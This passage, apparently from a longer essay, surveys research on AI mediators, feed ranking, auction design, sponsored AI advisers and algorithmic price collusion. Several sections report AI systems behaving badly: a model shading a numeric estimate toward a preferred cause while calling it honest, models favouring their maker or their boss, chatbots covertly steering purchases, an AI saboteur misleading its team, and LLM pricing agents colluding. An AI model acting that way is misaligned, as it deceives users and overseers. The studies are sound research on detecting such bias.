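In these studies, most participants had little reason to be angry with each other. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation in a more hostile setting. The 164 participants each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer had bought a basketball shirt for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived, while the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. They had posted bad reviews of each other and had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

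The disputes had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. For the AI mediator, one version of GPT-5 decided when to intervene and a larger one wrote the messages. These were the impasse rates, the shares of disputes that ended without a settlement:

| | Disputes | No settlement |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 26 (47.3%) |
| No mediator | 59 | 32 (54.2%) |
| Human mediator | 50 | 29 (58.0%) |

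The differences aren't statistically significant (χ² = 1.26, p = 0.53). If mediation had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about half the time.

The effect on emotion was clearer. GPT-4.1 scored the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score for these emotions fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after (p < 0.01). It didn't change significantly after human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where an AI judged that a mediator would have stepped in. GPT-4.1's scores agreed moderately with people's own judgements of anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), so the result is best read as a modest fall in angry language in the seller's next message.

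Hale and Gratch also measured whether the parties found deals that suited both. Each side had 100 points to divide among the issues. The buyer put 57 on getting a refund and 14 on keeping the bad review up. A seller might put 60 on having that review removed and 20 on avoiding a refund. Trading a refund for the review's removal would then give the buyer 57 points and the seller 60, while refusing the refund and leaving the review up would give them 14 and 20. If the seller instead put 60 on avoiding a refund and 20 on removing the review, the trade would be worth 77 points in total, only 3 more than refusing the refund and leaving the review up.

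When the parties' priorities left more room for trades, disputes mediated by the AI tended to produce higher joint scores than those mediated by humans, though this result fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The same pattern was significant for the human sellers' points (p = 0.04) but not for the AI buyer's (p = 0.16). The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, which may explain the difference. The human mediators were novices recruited online, and professionals might have done much better.

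### Whether calmer parties get fairer settlements

Hale and Gratch's data can't settle this. Their joint score adds the two sides' points, so a deal worth 100 points to one side and 20 to the other scores the same as one worth 60 to each. They also recorded each side's points separately, but 60 points may not matter as much to a seller as to a buyer, for the same reason that Kim's ratings couldn't be compared directly with Ida's.

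The points also don't measure who was right. If the listing was accurate and the buyer misread it, the seller may owe nothing. If the seller sent the wrong shirt, the buyer deserves a refund even if the seller hates giving one. In either case, the highest joint score could come from an unjust settlement. And since the buyer was a language model, its points don't represent anyone's welfare.

Calming people during a dispute could help or harm them. Hale and Gratch cite evidence that anger can make a dispute harder to resolve, but also that it can win concessions in ordinary bargaining. Many professional mediators encourage people to express emotion because it can reveal what they feel is at stake. A mediator that calms someone with a strong claim might lead them to accept less than they are due. To test this, researchers would need two human parties and a case in which independent judges had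 already decided what each was owed. They could then vary the mediator's calming messages separately from its suggested trades and see which brought settlements closer to the judges' decision.

Other experiments suggest that a better experience doesn't reliably lead to a better bargain. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a facilitator developed by having a language model write and revise its own rules, using records of earlier discussions. People reported less friction with this facilitator than participants in an earlier study had with ones that followed hand-written instructions (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale). But in a negotiation over real money, 76.8% of groups agreed on a valid split, compared with 84.6% in the earlier study. The drop could be chance (p = 0.11), and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

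A mediator can also make people feel supported while making compromise harder. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for an imaginary dispute with roommates by talking to an AI or a professional human mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by a similar amount in both groups. But the AI affirmed what students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. In a second study, new instructions lowered the AI's affirmation rate to 16.8%. The students never negotiated, so the effect on settlements is unknown.

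The most encouraging result comes from negotiations between pairs of people. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 participants bargained over the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had finished, a language model interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised deal. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11), and they considered it fairer. Both sides were protected because either could refuse the revised deal and keep the original. But both people can prefer a revised deal that gives nearly all of the extra value to one of them, just as both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could accept a biased mediator.

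## Testing whether a system serves its participants or its designer

A mediator can satisfy both sides of a dispute and still give most of the gains to whoever pays for it. When a system fails its participants, the remedy depends on the cause. There are three main causes, and any of them could affect the navigation app:

- The designer wants something else, such as a shopping centre's payments for passing traffic.
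- The goal is a poor stand-in for welfare, as total driving time is if the same drivers always get the ring road.
- The model has leanings that nobody chose. The company builds the app on a language model whose training data described poorer districts as dangerous, and the app avoids them although nobody asked it to.

A better measure of welfare won't help if the designer doesn't want drivers to benefit, and even a well-meaning designer can't correct a bias they don't know about.

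### Two honest auctions

Auctions show the effect of a designer's aims clearly, because we can calculate exactly who gains. Suppose two people bid for an item in a second-price auction. Each person's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the other's. On average, the higher value is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3. Both people bid honestly, so on average the winner gets an item worth 2/3 and pays the seller 1/3, which leaves the bidders with a combined gain of 1/3.

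Now suppose the seller sets a minimum price of 1/2, which is the one that brings in the most money:

| Bidders' values | Chance | Seller gets | Bidders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| One above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Average** | | **5/12** | **1/6** |

The bidders' gain has halved, from 1/3 to 1/6. Half of what they lost goes to the seller. The other half, 1/12, is lost to everyone because the item stays unsold when both bidders value it below 1/2, even though both wanted it.

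Honest bidding is still the best strategy, because the minimum price works like an extra bid of 1/2 that the bidders can't influence. Both auctions are therefore incentive-compatible, and both meet the participation constraint, since nobody does worse by bidding than by not bidding. Neither property shows whom an auction serves. Honest bids give the designer accurate information, which the designer can use for anyone's benefit.

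Researchers have trained neural networks to design auctions for both purposes. Returning money to bidders is useful when the aim is to get something to whoever values it most rather than to raise revenue. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of a government selling licences to build hospitals or parks. An auction can return money without giving anyone a reason to lie if each person's rebate depends only on the other people's bids. Suppose three people bid £9, £6 and £3, and each gets back a third of the second-highest bid among the other two. The winner pays the second-highest bid overall, £6, and the rebates are £1, £1 and £2, so £4 of the £6 goes back to the bidders.

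*Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms through Neural Networks* (2018) introduced networks that learn such rebates. According to *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022), the researchers generated many random bids and trained the network to maximize the total rebate without returning more than the bidders had paid.

RegretNet, a system from *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), maximises the seller's revenue instead. Its training score rewards revenue and penalises "regret", the amount a bidder could gain by lying. It came close to the highest possible revenue in auctions where economists know the best design, and found new designs for auctions where they don't. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out that some regret remains and that researchers can only measure it by experiment. Even with zero regret,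 RegretNet's objective would still be the seller's revenue.

### Twitter's ranking algorithm

A social media feed is a kind of mediator between the people who write posts and the people who read them, and a single feed can affect many millions of people. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted to see what such an algorithm selected.

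In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. They then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations:

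| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so the algorithm raised engagement partly by showing people political tweets they said they would rather not see. But people slightly preferred its choices overall, so these results don't show that it served them badly in general.

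Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed, but mainly because the simulated feed left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided. Replacing the designer's goal with what each user asks for may therefore please individual users but do little to improve relations between them.

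The study captured only one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The simulated feed could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and the algorithm had already selected half of them. The results also can't show why the feed diverged from what people wanted. Twitter may have wanted engagement because attention brings in advertising money, or it may have been trying to serve users and chosen a poor measure of what they value.

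### Newer evidence from feeds

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on wellbeing.

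Switching the algorithm off for people who were already using it didn't reverse the political shift, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. If a system's influence persists after it is removed, people will look much the same with and without it, and anyone who tests the system by removing it may wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

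The shift may also have happened without an order from the owner. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

Researchers with better intentions can also produce mixed results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But people also reported slightly worse experiences on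 the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly in two of the five groups.

Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always conflict with a company's interest in attention. Participants' worse experiences also matter, because the researchers wanted to reduce polarisation, while participants may have cared more about enjoying their feeds.

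### Leanings that nobody chose

In the charity experiment, facilitators moved money away from a women's fund although their instructions didn't mention it. A language model can also have consistent preferences that affect its answers. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for such preferences by changing a question in one detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

In one test, a user asks how many spots there are on all the world's living giraffes and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a certain number, money will go to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version swaps the causes. Most models gave different estimates depending on which answer would help the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 36 million, just far enough to fall below the 40 million threshold, while repeatedly describing its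 estimate as honest.

In a more practical test, models estimated how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its maker, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its maker, Google. Betley and colleagues designed these tasks for the study, and many of the biases were small. But an operator who read only the model's explanations would often miss them.

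Models may also favour whoever they report to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether an imaginary company should cut an investment. Cutting it would raise this year's income, and the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if income reached a target. They varied who the model reported to and told every model to be objective. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when income was just short of the target than when income was just above it. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the difference was 4.3 points.

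The difference between these two increases is only weak evidence of loyalty (p = 0.065 in a one-sided test). A follow-up with four models gave stronger evidence, with an increase of 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's boss and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. Three of the original eight models showed no significant increase when reporting to the chief executive, and several of the eight were already old or small by 2026. A designer would therefore need to test the model it planned to use.

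Even experts can adopt a model's leaning without realising it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent. At each of four decisions with two defensible approaches, a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for. The specialists chose the agent's side 86% of the time. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since either approach was reasonable, but the results show that a designer can't rule out influence by asking people for their reasons.

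### Advisers with a hidden sponsor

The clearest evidence about sponsors comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Afterwards, they asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person was scored on the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing, and the detection score is the average across people.

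| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels made no significant difference to people's choices. One reason may be that the chatbots did much of their persuading by talking down the other books, which had no labels. They added caveats about those books or gave them short, flat descriptions, and both were more strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book than praise for the sponsored book was.

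People could keep their book or take $1 instead. They kept it about equally often in every condition, and most of those who kept it stuck with that choice after learning about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But because they chose the sponsored books at random, those books were on average no worse than the others. The experiment shows that a sponsor can take over people's choices, but it doesn't measure how much that hurts them.

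Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases or emotional problems. Some advisers had a secret goal of promoting an option that really was worse, and they raised the odds of people preferring such an option by roughly five to eight times. Yet between 76% and 87% of people called these advisers helpful. For emotional problems, one kind of misleading adviser got almost the same rating as the neutral one (86.5% against 87.2%). High satisfaction is therefore very weak evidence that an adviser serves the user's interests.

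Some evidence suggests that people can protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when the operator gently nudged them to. A short user request for a comparison table largely prevented this in the 12 models on which the request was tested. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots were less persuasive if people learned beforehand that the chatbot intended to persuade them. But Salvi and colleagues' warning had little effect, so the wording or setting probably matters.

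These experiments don't reflect how companies usually sell advertising today. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the main assistants label adverts and generally keep them apart from their answers. ChatGPT, for example, may show adverts below its responses to some users.

All of this research is about one person and one adviser. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have given a group's mediator a sponsor's secret goal and measured whether the group noticed. *Learning to Lie* (2025) comes fairly close, but the AI assistant that learned to mislead its human team was a saboteur, not a mediator working for a sponsor. Groups might do better than individuals because one suspicious member can warn the rest, or worse because a sponsor may need to sway only one or two undecided people to change the group's decision.

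### Testing a mediator that one side pays for

Suppose a property company pays for an AI mediator to settle disputes with departing tenants over deposits of £1,000. The mediator is designed to close as many disputes as possible within a week. The company calls it neutral, and a tenants' association wants to check whether it is. The company is a participant as well as the designer, so it is entitled to some of the benefit. The results below are invented.

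The association could start by comparing the mediator with no system and with a simple rule. It randomly assigns disputes to direct negotiation, the mediator, or a form that each side fills in before splitting the deposit evenly:

| | Tenant gets | Company gets | Lost in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | £400 | £400 | £200 |
| Form and even split | £480 | £480 | £40 |
| Mediator | £430 | £550 | £20 |

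The mediator wastes the least money and leaves both sides better off than direct negotiation. If the comparison had left out the simple rule, the association might have stopped there. But tenants get £50 more with the form than with the mediator, so the company gets all of the gain from using the mediator instead of the form. The comparison doesn't show what each side deserves. A tenant who caused no damage, for example, should get back the whole £1,000, so the association would also need independent judges to decide a sample of cases.

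Real systems might not even beat direct negotiation. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that the mediator that is best for a firm can leave its workers worse off than talking to each other directly. If the workers can refuse the mediator, the firm may give them vaguer information, so a system that passes this test may still tell people less.

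Averages can also hide losers. Suppose two thirds of the tenants write fluent English:

| | Fluent tenants | Other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | £430 | £340 |
| Mediator | £500 | £290 |

The average tenant gains £30 from the mediator, but a third of tenants lose £50. The association can detect these losses only if it records how well tenants write English, and if it checks dozens of subgroups, some will appear to lose by chance. It should also measure more than one outcome. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an AI system that passed on messages for the junior member in groups of one junior and three seniors. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, so the system would have looked successful if only participation had been measured. This result is tentative because the study had only 24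 groups across three conditions.

The association could then let tenants who have tried both the mediator and the form choose which to use next, with money at stake, much like the votes between planners' rules. This would reveal drawbacks that the first table leaves out, such as stress. But most tenants have only one such dispute, so they would have to practise on made-up cases. They might also choose the mediator because it is polite and quick, without noticing that it favours the company. Even tenants who noticed might accept it if their only alternative was direct negotiation, just as Column accepts the biased mediator. The association should therefore ask them to choose again after showing them both tables.

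To find out why tenants do badly, the association could change the mediator's instructions while keeping the same model:

| Mediator's goal | Reports to | Tenant gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close disputes within a week | Company | £430 | £550 |
| Close disputes within a week | Independent body | £445 | £535 |
| Goal written jointly by tenants and company | Independent body | £490 | £490 |

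Here, reporting to the company costs tenants £15, and the goal costs them another £45. The goal could have this effect without mentioning money. Many tenants need their deposit quickly to pay for their next home, so pressing them to give in is the fastest way to close a dispute.

The model might have other biases that remain in all three versions. The association could look for them by swapping the words "tenant" and "company" in otherwise identical claims, as Betley and colleagues changed one detail of a question. This can only detect biases that somebody thinks to test for. Agreeing on a joint goal may also be hard, though *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) shows a possible approach for feeds, in which users set the weight of various values and a language model ranks posts accordingly.

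The association also needs to know whether the company or a tenant can gain by lying. Suppose the company can get £80 more by claiming £600 of damage when the real figure is £300. It has thousands of disputes in which to learn this, while a tenant has only one. The association could pay volunteers to try to cheat the mediator, or train a program to search for profitable lies, roughly as RegretNet's designers do. If they found none, that would be some evidence that the mediator doesn't reward lying, though an untried lie might still work. As the two auctions show, it wouldn't be evidence about whom the mediator favours.

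A developer would probably try all this on simulated tenants first, because it is cheap. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents with assigned beliefs agreed more often than the people they were imitating. Simulated tenants might likewise settle when real tenants would refuse, which would make the mediator look better than it is. The final test therefore needs real people with real money at stake. Even then, a trial of a few weeks could miss slow changes, such as tenants learning that it isn't worth complaining.

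None of these tests can show whether the company wanted cheaper settlements or just chose a bad measure, because the same goal has the same effects whatever the motive. To find out, the association would need the company's instructions and records of why it chose them. A design like that of Liu and colleagues would help, since their facilitator follows a rulebook that people can read and cites the rules behind each decision. The company's response to the results would also be evidence, because a company that wanted fair settlements would have good reason to change the goal once it knew that the mediator costs a third of its tenants £50 each, and one that kept the goal could no longer call that loss an accident.

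## Harm to people outside the cooperating group

The tenants' association can test the deposit mediator thoroughly because its members use it. But tests on participants can't detect harm to people who never use a system, and those people may lose the most when the system works well, as in the standard example of price-fixing.

### A cartel that serves its members perfectly

Suppose buyers want 10 − P units of a product at price P, and each unit costs 2 to make. If sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price falls to 2. If they cooperate, they set the price at 6, which maximises their total profit, (P − 2) × (10 − P).

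| | Price | Units sold | Buyers gain | Sellers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 2 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Sellers cooperate | 6 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Buyers gain the difference between what each unit is worth to them and what they pay for it. At a price of 2, the first unit is worth nearly 10 and the last about 2, so buyers gain an average of 4 on each of 8 units. The cartel costs them 24. Sellers get 16 of that, and the other 8 is lost because sellers no longer make four units that buyers value at more than they cost to make.

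The cartel solves a social dilemma for the sellers. With two sellers, each gets 8 when both charge 6, but either could take nearly all 16 by charging slightly less. If both undercut each other, they end up with nothing. A mediator that holds the price at 6 produces a Pareto improvement for the sellers, splits the gains equally and does exactly what they want, but buyers lose more the better it works.

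### Exclusion, coercion and punishment

Cooperation helps those who cooperate but can hurt anyone they leave out, a danger that Dafoe and colleagues discussed in their 2020 agenda. Online reputation systems, for instance, help criminals trade with each other. Cooperation can also undermine useful competition, as when students share answers in an exam or firms agree on prices.

They also warned that many cooperative skills are useful for coercion. Someone who understands what people need can see where they are vulnerable, and someone who can make believable promises can usually make believable threats. The fair and biased mediators in the Prisoner's Dilemma relied on the same threat to defect.

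A designer can't simply remove the coercion and keep the cooperation, because cooperation often depends on punishment. People can rely on a contract partly because a court will penalise whoever breaks it. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups has been one of the main reasons people have learned to cooperate within them.

### Is more cooperative ability good on balance?

Despite these dangers, Dafoe and colleagues propose as a starting point that large, widespread gains in cooperative ability tend to make people better off overall. They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" and give three arguments for it.

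One argument is that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. If many people become better at cooperating, the direct benefits should often be larger than the harm. But second-order effects can still be large. In the cartel example, outsiders lose 24 and insiders gain 16.

The argument is stronger if the buyers can cooperate too. They could jointly pay the sellers 18 to charge a price of 2. Buyers would then keep 14 instead of 8, sellers would get 18 instead of 16, and the total would return to 32. Broad cooperative ability can recover what the cartel wastes, but buyers would still have far less than the 32 they had under competition. Thousands of buyers, each tempted to let the others pay, would also be much harder to organise than two sellers. AI tools that helped buyers organise would be the best support for the hypothesis.

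Dafoe and colleagues argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They extend the argument to destructive power, noting that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much more careful with each other. The argument depends on both sides gaining about equally. Even then, both sides spend resources without gaining an advantage, and a single failure of deterrence could do more harm than decades of restraint prevented. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the argument works best for skills that only transfer wealth.

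The remaining argument is that single cells gave way to complex organisms, and tribes to cities, states and global trade, which suggests that large cooperative structures do better than small parasitic ones. But a structure can spread without being good for people, as empires do by conquest. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think competition between groups probably drove these transitions. If so, much of the successful cooperation in history involved losses for other groups, and any assessment of cooperation has to include those losses.

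The hypothesis is plausible if everyone affected gets similar tools and can bargain with the others. It is much less plausible when a tool reaches sellers before buyers, as pricing software has.

### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can reach cartel-like prices by trial and error. Their programs had no instructions to collude and couldn't communicate. The researchers measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured:

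Δ = (profit reached − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With two sellers, Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9. In the cartel above, a value of 0.8 would mean a profit of 12.8 out of 16.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both then returned gradually to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a cut, and they made only modest extra profits. But the programs took around 850,000 periods to learn in a typical setting, which made it doubtful that real firms would use them.

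Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level. The sellers earned close to monopoly profits when their instructions repeated the importance of profit. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions pointed out that lower prices usually increase sales.

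The agents that set higher prices also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the recorded runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

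Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that collusion among AI sellers often breaks down when the sellers differ. They ran the agents on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and told some to care about long-run profit and others only about immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
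| One with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simple learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers don't always protect buyers. When the sellers were models of different sizes, the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed, so prices stayed high.

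How a firm sets up its pricing agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller takes every customer and most standard learning programs end up near the competitive price. Language-model agents kept prices high if they chose a new price every period after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices. Agents that saw summaries and only occasionally updated a range of prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting an agent's prompt and underlying model isn't enough to predict how it will behave in a market.

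### Evidence from petrol, rents and the courts

Evidence from real markets matters more than evidence from simulations, because simulated buyers can't switch to cycling or complain to a newspaper. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In a working-paper version, they estimated that margins rose by 9% at stations with local competitors. Where there were only two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because a lone adopter should also have gained something if the software had only helped stations forecast demand.

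Many landlords can give their data to the same rent-setting software company and receive recommendations from it. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) used US data from 2005 to 2019. Landlords with the software charged less in downturns and more in recoveries. Pricing by landlords who shared the same software fitted a model of joint profit maximisation better than a model of competition. The estimated cost to renters was $25 a month for each of 4.2 million homes, or about $105 million a month. The size of the effect is uncertain, because slides on the study give $53 per home instead. The slides also describe the results as "not forensic evidence of collusion".

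Pooled data can raise rents without any coordination. If landlords all learn that demand is stronger than they thought, each may raise rents independently. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate this effect from coordination in software from RealPage, the company at the centre of the US lawsuits. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, cites reporting that the software may flag landlords who charge less than the recommended rent. Flagging looks more like the punishment in Calvano's simulations than like information sharing, though it is a mild penalty.

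The legal position is also unsettled. Doane, Froeb and colleagues point out that RealPage settled with the US Justice Department without a fine, an admission of wrongdoing or a court finding that it broke the law. They consider it an open question whether the software raised rents. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) compares two courts that both thought the landlords' alleged conduct would make no sense without collusion, but disagreed about how to judge it. The RealPage court chose a test that weighs a practice's harms against its benefits, partly because the landlords had joined at different times and hadn't handed over pricing completely.

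In July 2026, a US appeals court revived a case about Atlantic City hotels, as Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave private data to a shared pricing platform, knew their competitors were doing the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. The court decided only that these allegations, if true, would be enough to support a case.

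A court can examine a decision to join a shared platform, but when programs learn separately to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to find. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that it is hard to say that a simple program intends anything, and that existing laws may not cover what it does. Buyers' own AI agents might not protect them either. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

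### Unequal access to capable agents

Some people will have worse agents than the people they deal with, or none. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite early evidence that when AI assistants negotiate with each other, the more capable ones get better deals for their users. This is a problem for the argument that gains in coercive skill cancel out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls such gaps "agentic inequality". It suggests that access to AI is not much more unequal today than access to other internet services, but that this could change as models get better results by using more computing power on a task. Richer users could then buy better results in every negotiation.

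Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving all users the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would spend in auctions for shared resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered such a division fair if nobody would swap their purchases and leftover money for anyone else's. Suppose two users start with 100 tokens each, and one pays 70 for a beach hotel while the other pays 20 for a hotel in town. The division is fair by Dworkin's standard if the first user prefers the beach hotel and 30 tokens, and the second prefers the town hotel and 80 tokens.

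Now suppose the first user's agent is better at bidding and gets the beach hotel for 30 tokens. The second user may well prefer that hotel and the remaining 70 tokens to their own result, so equal budgets haven't produced a fair outcome. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and that the auction would need additional measures for people who have no agent or don't want one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that governments could subsidise access to agents. This would help people who have no agent, but it wouldn't close the gap if others could spend more.

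### Who should count

An app that counts only its users ignores the families beside the ring road. It could instead count everyone a decision affects, but a loss to outsiders can't be enough to rule a decision out, because almost every decision makes somebody worse off. A new bakery takes customers from the old one, and breaking up the cartel leaves its sellers 16 worse off. People can have a right to have their losses counted without having a right to block the decision, since a veto would let the sellers keep their cartel.

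Adding up gains and losses gives a sensible answer here, since buyers gain 24 when the cartel ends. But the same method can also justify seriously harming a few outsiders for the convenience of many users, just as a majority can outvote a minority inside the group. There is a good case for protecting outsiders' health and basic rights whatever the total.

Consulting outsiders would also give the designer better information. The families by the ring road know whether traffic is worse for them at six in the morning or at nine, which the designer can't learn from the app's data on driving times. But some harms are spread too widely for consultation to help much. Tomašev and colleagues give the carbon footprint of running AI agents as an example.

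Nobody can consult future people, and they can't refuse to take part or withhold anything that present people need. In Koster and colleagues' shared-pool game, the players can keep about 57 of the 200 units each round without shrinking the pool. A planner that maximises their earnings over 40 rounds should let them keep all 200 in the last round. They would gain 143 more units, but anyone who came later would have an empty pool that never recovers. The designer chooses how many rounds the planner counts, and counting even one later round at full value would lead it to preserve the pool, because the next players could take at least 200 units from it.

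### Comparing the remedies

Bringing outsiders into the group is the most direct remedy, but the result depends on the welfare function. If a mediator in the cartel example counts the buyers as one person and the sellers as another, and measures their welfare by their gains, the sum of the two gains is highest at a price of 2, their product at 4 and the smaller gain at about 4.67. The last two formulas favour a price well above cost because sellers gain nothing at 2.

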